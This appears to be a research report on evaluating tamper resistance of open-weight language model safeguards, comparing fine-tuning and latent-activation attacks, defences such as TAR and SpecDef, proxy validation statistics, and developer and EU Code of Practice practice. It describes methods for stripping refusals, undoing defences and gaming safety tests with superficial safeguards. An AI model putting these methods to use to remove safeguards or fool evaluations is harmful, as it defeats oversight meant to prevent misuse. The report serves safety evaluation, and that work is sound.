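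A defence could fail the "higher than at release" test and still prevent most of the harm, as VAA did on Zephyr. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative, and the Llama-3.1 results are the strongest evidence against the defences in that comparison. Each run used only one random seed, which matters given what Qi and colleagues found.

The study doesn't measure how well the defended models withstood the perturbations they were trained against. Vaccine might have failed because resistance to perturbed activations doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, or because the training never produced much resistance. An evaluator would need to run a latent attack on each defended model before fine-tuning it to tell which explanation is right. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat training against a bounded perturbation as evidence that a model will withstand a long attack.

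### Reading a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues plot cost curves, which show harmfulness and capability against the amount of training. Suppose an undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.4 after 300 steps and a defended one after 1,200. The defence makes the attack take four times as many steps, and this delay appears as the horizontal distance between the curves. The vertical distance at step 300 might suggest that the defence works almost perfectly, while at step 3,000 it might suggest that the defence does nothing. A test that stopped at either point would miss the delay, which is this defence's main benefit.

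A curve also shows whether harmfulness was still rising at the last checkpoint. If it was, the final score is a lower bound on what more training would achieve. Plotting capability alongside harmfulness shows when the model would be most useful to an attacker, which may be well before training ends, as in VAA's run on Qwen3.

Early checkpoints can make a defence look better than it is. In these runs, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so it was still low at step 100. An attacker who planned to train for only 100 steps would use a different schedule and probably do more damage. The undefended model had the same warmup, so the gap between the defended and undefended models is more reliable than either model's result alone.

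Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reduce the curve to a single number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

S(t) is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong after t steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two keeps a safe but useless model from scoring well. For example, TAR's safety averaged 0.917 over 500 steps, but its capability averaged only 0.144, and it came last of 11 models with a score of 0.145.

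The published scores are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run, and an average doesn't show when the safeguard failed. A model with S at 0.7 for the first half of an attack and 0.3 for the second gets the same score as one that stays at 0.5, if their capability is equal and constant. The scores also depend on more than resistance to tampering. Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, came first with 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. That difference is too small to mean much, given 100 questions per test and two different base models.

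The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calculates the price of an attack as the cost per step times the number of steps, and estimates that 10,000 steps on one of the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $200. At 2 cents a step, a defence that raised the number of steps needed from 100 to 1,000 would add about $18. These models are fairly small, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

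### How far a defence can slow fine-tuning

If defences mainly buy time, it matters how much they could buy in principle. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result in optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the fastest general method that uses only gradients is certain to come within ε of the lowest loss after

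k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the released model's weights, θ* is the weights the attacker wants, and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This is a number of steps that is sure to be enough, so a larger k doesn't prove that every attack must take longer. But it does show what a defence could try to change. Rosati and colleagues argue that the distance from θ₀ to θ* is usually small, because a trained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks. That leaves the curvature. Because k grows with the square root of L, making it ten times as large takes about 100 times the curvature.

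High curvature in one direction slows training because it requires a small learning rate, which usually applies to every direction. If a loss has a curvature of 1 in two directions, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. But if the curvature in one direction rises to 10,000, a safe learning rate is about 0.0001, and covering 90% of the distance to the minimum in the other direction takes about 23,000 steps.

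SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues built on this idea, multiplies the strongest components of a few weight matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model gives essentially the same answers as before, but ordinary fine-tuning makes it break down. With a large enough factor, this happened at every learning rate they tried on Llama-3.1-8B. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights.

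They also measured how quickly fine-tuning at five learning rates overcame older defences. The table gives the number of steps until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%, or the final accuracy where a model had not passed 60% after 510 steps.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | Second-lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 20 |
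| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | Not passed (56%) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not passed (47%) | 40 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | Not passed (51%) | 66 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | Not passed (46%) | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | Not passed (31%) | 126 | 66 |

TAR appears almost unaffected after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but it fails after 126 steps at the next lowest. An evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would have overestimated the defence because the attack was weak.

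Comparing NPO with and without SAM is a fairly clean test of whether training against bounded weight perturbations helps. At the four higher learning rates, adding SAM delayed the attack by 0 to 17 steps. The larger delays are no bigger than the variation between seeds, so the benefit, if any, is small.

A model trained on filtered data passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest rate, although O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of their attacks. The results may conflict less than they seem to. The undefended model had lost no knowledge, yet it too started at 48% and needed some training to pass 60%, so some of the improvement in these runs probably came from practice at answering the test.

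Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands a defence like SpecDef can undo it. If the largest stretching factor in any of a model's n weight matrices is M, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers is enough to reduce it to the kth root of M. For example, a factor of 1,000,000 falls to 100 when k is 3. The defender can keep raising M, but the number of extra layers the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 10 million made the model about ten times larger and raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

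They conclude that slowing fine-tuning in this way can help prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but can't provide security against a capable one. The proof covers defences that work by raising curvature through the weight matrices. It doesn't obviously apply to data filtering, which slows an attack by leaving the model with more to learn.

SpecDef also shows that a latent test can sometimes be a better guide than a fine-tuning test to what an informed attacker could do. At any layer SpecDef leaves unchanged, the activations and their effect on the output are the same as in the original model, so a latent attack there would succeed just as often. The SpecDef model would look extremely resistant in a standard fine-tuning test, but the latent test would correctly show no improvement.

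## Judging a proxy and using it before release

Most comparisons of latent attacks with fine-tuning come from research on other questions, such as prompt attacks or data filtering. They show that the two kinds of test can disagree, but not how often a latent test would mislead someone deciding whether to release a model. Measuring that would take a dedicated study.

### Designing a validation study

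The evaluator must first define the fine-tuning threat, because a model can withstand one attack and fail after a small change to the learning rate. The definition should cover the attacker's data, training methods, budget, number of attempts and tolerance for lost utility. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and noted a case outside this definition, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on. A proxy that predicts the results of one kind of attacker may not predict those of the other.

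The evaluator should settle the details of the latent test, including its layers, perturbation limits and pass mark, before seeing any fine-tuning results. Otherwise the evaluator can easily adjust the test until it agrees with fine-tuning on the models at hand, and that agreement doesn't show that the test would agree on a new model.

The set of models should combine many defences with several base models. Hossain and colleagues did this for fine-tuning attacks, applying seven defences to each of three base models. TAR lowered the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two. Testing only one of the three would have given the wrong idea of how well TAR works in general.

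To test whether the proxy works on unfamiliar defences, the evaluator should hold out whole families of them. Che and colleagues held out one unlearning method at a time when they predicted the results of prompt attacks. A stricter study would hold out RMU and RMU combined with latent adversarial training at the same time, because the two methods are so similar. The evaluator should also hold out whole families of base models.

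For the claim that the proxy ranks models correctly, the main result is a rank correlation on the held-out models, along with its uncertainty. For n independent models and a correlation r, a 95% confidence interval runs roughly between

tanh(artanh r − 1.96/√(n − 3)) and tanh(artanh r + 1.96/√(n − 3))

With 10 models, a correlation of 0.6 between proxy scores and fine-tuning results has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent. With 50 models, the interval narrows to between 0.39 and 0.75. Models with the same defence aren't independent, so it is better to estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole defence families. The proxy also has to predict fine-tuning results better than simpler measures do, such as a model's score before any attack or after a single step of fine-tuning. The models tested have to include some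 with defences that fine-tuning doesn't break, or there will be almost no variation to predict.

A correlation doesn't tell the evaluator how often a pass is wrong. For that, the study has to apply the pass mark and count two kinds of error separately:

false-pass rate = (models that pass the latent test but break under fine-tuning) / (all models that break under fine-tuning)

false-alarm rate = (models that fail the latent test but withstand fine-tuning) / (all models that withstand fine-tuning)

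A false pass can lead to a release that nobody can reverse, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing or a delayed release. A single accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight, so it can hide a high rate of false passes, the more serious error.

### Why a failure can mean more than a pass

In an invented example, an evaluator tests ten defended models, and fine-tuning breaks nine of them. The latent test flags six models, all among those nine.

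| | Breaks under fine-tuning | Withstands fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the latent test | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Passes the latent test | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The two tests agree on seven of the ten models. That is fewer than the nine an evaluator would get right by running no latent test and assuming that fine-tuning would break every model.

Three of the four models that pass the latent test break under fine-tuning. The chance that fine-tuning would break a given model was 90% before the test and is still 75% after a pass. A pass is therefore slightly reassuring, but far from enough to justify a release.

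All six models that fail the latent test also break under fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the test avoids false alarms, because only one model withstood fine-tuning, and a test that flagged six models at random would have missed that one 40% of the time. A better reason to take a failure seriously is that it demonstrates the harmful behaviour or, if the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts, the hazardous knowledge. A pass shows only that one search did not find the behaviour or knowledge.

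The false-pass rate in the example is three out of nine, or 33%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need no false passes among 59 independent models that fine-tuning breaks. The 65 models of Che and colleagues come from only eight unlearning methods, so they are not independent enough to meet this requirement.

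A pass is also stronger evidence of robustness when more defences work. Suppose fine-tuning broke only half of a group of 100 models, and the latent test kept the same error rates. All 50 robust models would pass, along with about 17 of the others, so about a quarter of the passes would be false. If fine-tuning broke all 100, every pass would be false. Current models are closer to that second case, since at least one attack broke each of the 21 models in the main comparison by Hossain and colleagues.

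An evaluator can reduce false passes by making the latent test stricter, for example with a larger perturbation limit. This tends to add false alarms, so the evaluator should choose the pass mark using some defence families and measure both error rates on others.

### When developers train against the test

Abliteration ranked ordinary defences fairly well until Kuo and colleagues added models trained to withstand it. The same could happen to any latent test that developers know their models must pass, even if it did well in a validation study.

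A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a model's score on the latent test is R + T, where R is resistance that carries over to fine-tuning and T is resistance that works only against the test. If R and T vary independently, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_T, the correlation between the latent score and R is

σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_T²)

If σ_R is 2 and σ_T is 1, the correlation is 0.89. Suppose developers then start to train against the test, some much harder than others, so that the average T rises and σ_T becomes 4. Latent scores go up, but the correlation falls to 0.45.

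The test can mislead even if the ranking of models doesn't change. If every developer added 4 points to T, a model that used to score 3 against a pass mark of 5 would now pass with a 7, although fine-tuning would break it just as easily as before. The old pass mark would be too lenient, and nobody could tell from the latent scores alone.

Training against a test can also produce real resistance, and then R rises as well. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing defence trains against a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that training against more varied ones might protect models more generally. Nobody has shown this yet for strong fine-tuning attacks.

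Hossain and colleagues tuned TAR, as well as Booster, against a weakened fine-tuning attack. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the tuned version of TAR lowered the score after that attack from 0.39 to 0.22, but like Booster it did little against the full-strength attack. It therefore seems optimistic to expect more protection against strong fine-tuning from preparing for a latent attack than from preparing for weak fine-tuning.

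Building 30 versions of a model and releasing the one with the best latent score also favours resistance that is specific to the test, even if the developer never used the latent attack in training. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test would make results easier to compare, but it would also be easier to game if its details were public and never changed.

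Evaluators can limit the effects of overfitting to the proxy by keeping some layers, perturbation limits and prompts secret, and by asking developers which attacks they used to train models or choose between versions. They also need to repeat the validation as new defences appear, because a correlation measured on last year's models may not hold for models built to pass the test.

### What developers do before releasing weights

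OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for ability in biology and cybersecurity, and also trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusal rates close to 0% without reducing general ability. The biology and cybersecurity training also taught the model to use web browsing and other tools. On OpenAI's own biology evaluations, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In simulated computer networks, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model could complete an attack without hints.

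These results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may understate what an attacker could achieve, because its training sets were fairly small and its tools simple. It also weighed how gpt-oss compared with open-weight models already available, but it didn't fine-tune those models, so their worst-case capability could be higher than the comparison suggests. It warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk, could together reach a dangerous level of capability. The body of the paper reports no latent attack.

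METR made 17 recommendations on these tests, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. The sixth asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, OpenAI's category for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them. Undisclosed thresholds would also be a problem for a latent test, because outsiders can't count false passes without knowing the pass mark.

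Few other developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different developer. They counted steering and pruning as tampering, along with fine-tuning, and found tampering tests reported only for gpt-oss. The nine families with no reported tests include Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. None of the ten therefore has a reported latent test, although developers may have run tests without publishing them.

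There are some signs that the problem is getting more attention in 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which accompanied the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, describes a policy of safety testing, staged releases and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Outside tests can also come after release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Anthropic used abliteration on Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 and that the model's refusal rate fell to 6%.

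### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed official guidance here is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission (2025) published to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can follow the Code or show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

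Developers who sign this chapter commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how they release the model. They also commit to testing their safeguards under such pressure and to eliciting the model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could. The appendix on evaluations mentions fine-tuning but not latent attacks. It does provide for giving evaluators access to activations and gradients where appropriate, and latent attacks require that access.

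A developer could therefore include a latent test, but would have to justify using it to predict fine-tuning. Evaluations under the Code need external validity, which the European Commission defines as calibration that allows results to serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". This would be hard to claim for a latent test whose false-pass rate nobody has measured. Developers also have to apply a safety margin that accounts for possible errors in their assessments and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A record of false passes on earlier models would be direct evidence for setting that margin. Developers have to update the risk report they send to regulators if later developments undermine an evaluation's external validity, as widespread training against a latent test might well do.

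A latent test would fit more easily into the development process. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes lighter evaluations that signatories also run at chosen points in a model's life, which don't have to meet the full standard. If a latent attack suddenly worked better on one checkpoint than on an earlier one, the developer would have a reason to look more closely, even without knowing how well the test predicts vulnerability to fine-tuning attacks.

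### Is a latent test worth running when fine-tuning is available?

The case against using a latent test for this purpose is that the evaluator can fine-tune the model directly. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra describes removing the safeguards of several capable open-weight models as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Direct tests are also practical on fairly large models. Hossain and colleagues tried 30 configurations of a LoRA attack on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, and reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 and 0.93.

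In the 2025 talk, Casper also argued that fine-tuning draws out harmful capabilities at least as well as any other known method, even when a capability appears only in response to an unknown trigger. SpecDef is an exception. It blocks ordinary fine-tuning but not latent attacks, so a latent attack can reveal capabilities that an ordinary fine-tuning test would miss.

Using a latent test to decide which models need a full fine-tuning test could save compute, though probably less than a short fine-tuning run would. Let F be the compute needed for a 40-run fine-tuning search on one model. In the invented example, searching on all ten models takes 10F. If a latent test takes F/5, roughly the estimate for a single embedding attack, then testing all ten models and searching on the four that pass takes 2F + 4F = 6F. A single fine-tuning run takes only F/40, so if it flagged the same six models,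 the total would be 0.25F + 4F = 4.25F. It would probably flag more than six, because it is a weaker version of the attack the evaluator wants to predict.

Fine-tuning tests become expensive when an evaluator wants to know, as OpenAI did, how capable a well-funded attacker could make a model. A low-cost proxy would be most valuable here, but latent attacks are badly suited to the question. OpenAI attributes most of its model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. A latent attack might estimate the effect of removing refusals, but it can't train a model to use a browser.

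The best argument for including latent attacks is still that they are a threat in their own right. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore calls for tests of prompts, internal representations and weights before release, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have focused on fine-tuning and neglected other kinds of tampering. Latent attacks also help distinguish knowledge a model already had from knowledge it gained through fine-tuning.

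Casper and colleagues suggest that a proxy could also be used to check the thousands of modified models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Fine-tuning each one would take a great deal of compute, and so would a latent attack, because every model needs its own search. A score calculated from the weights, such as FRAG, takes only seconds and would suit this job better if researchers could show that it works across more kinds of defence. It also requires the original weights for comparison, and these may not be available for every model.

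The case for testing directly is stronger when the goal is to predict fine-tuning. An evaluator with limited compute should start with a short fine-tuning run, because failing it is enough to show that a model's safeguard is weak. The evaluator can then use most of the remaining compute for longer and better-tuned runs against the models that pass. A latent attack is worth adding at that stage, because these models are the most likely to have a defence that blocks training without removing the harmful behaviour. A model that also passes the latent attack still needs the longer runs.
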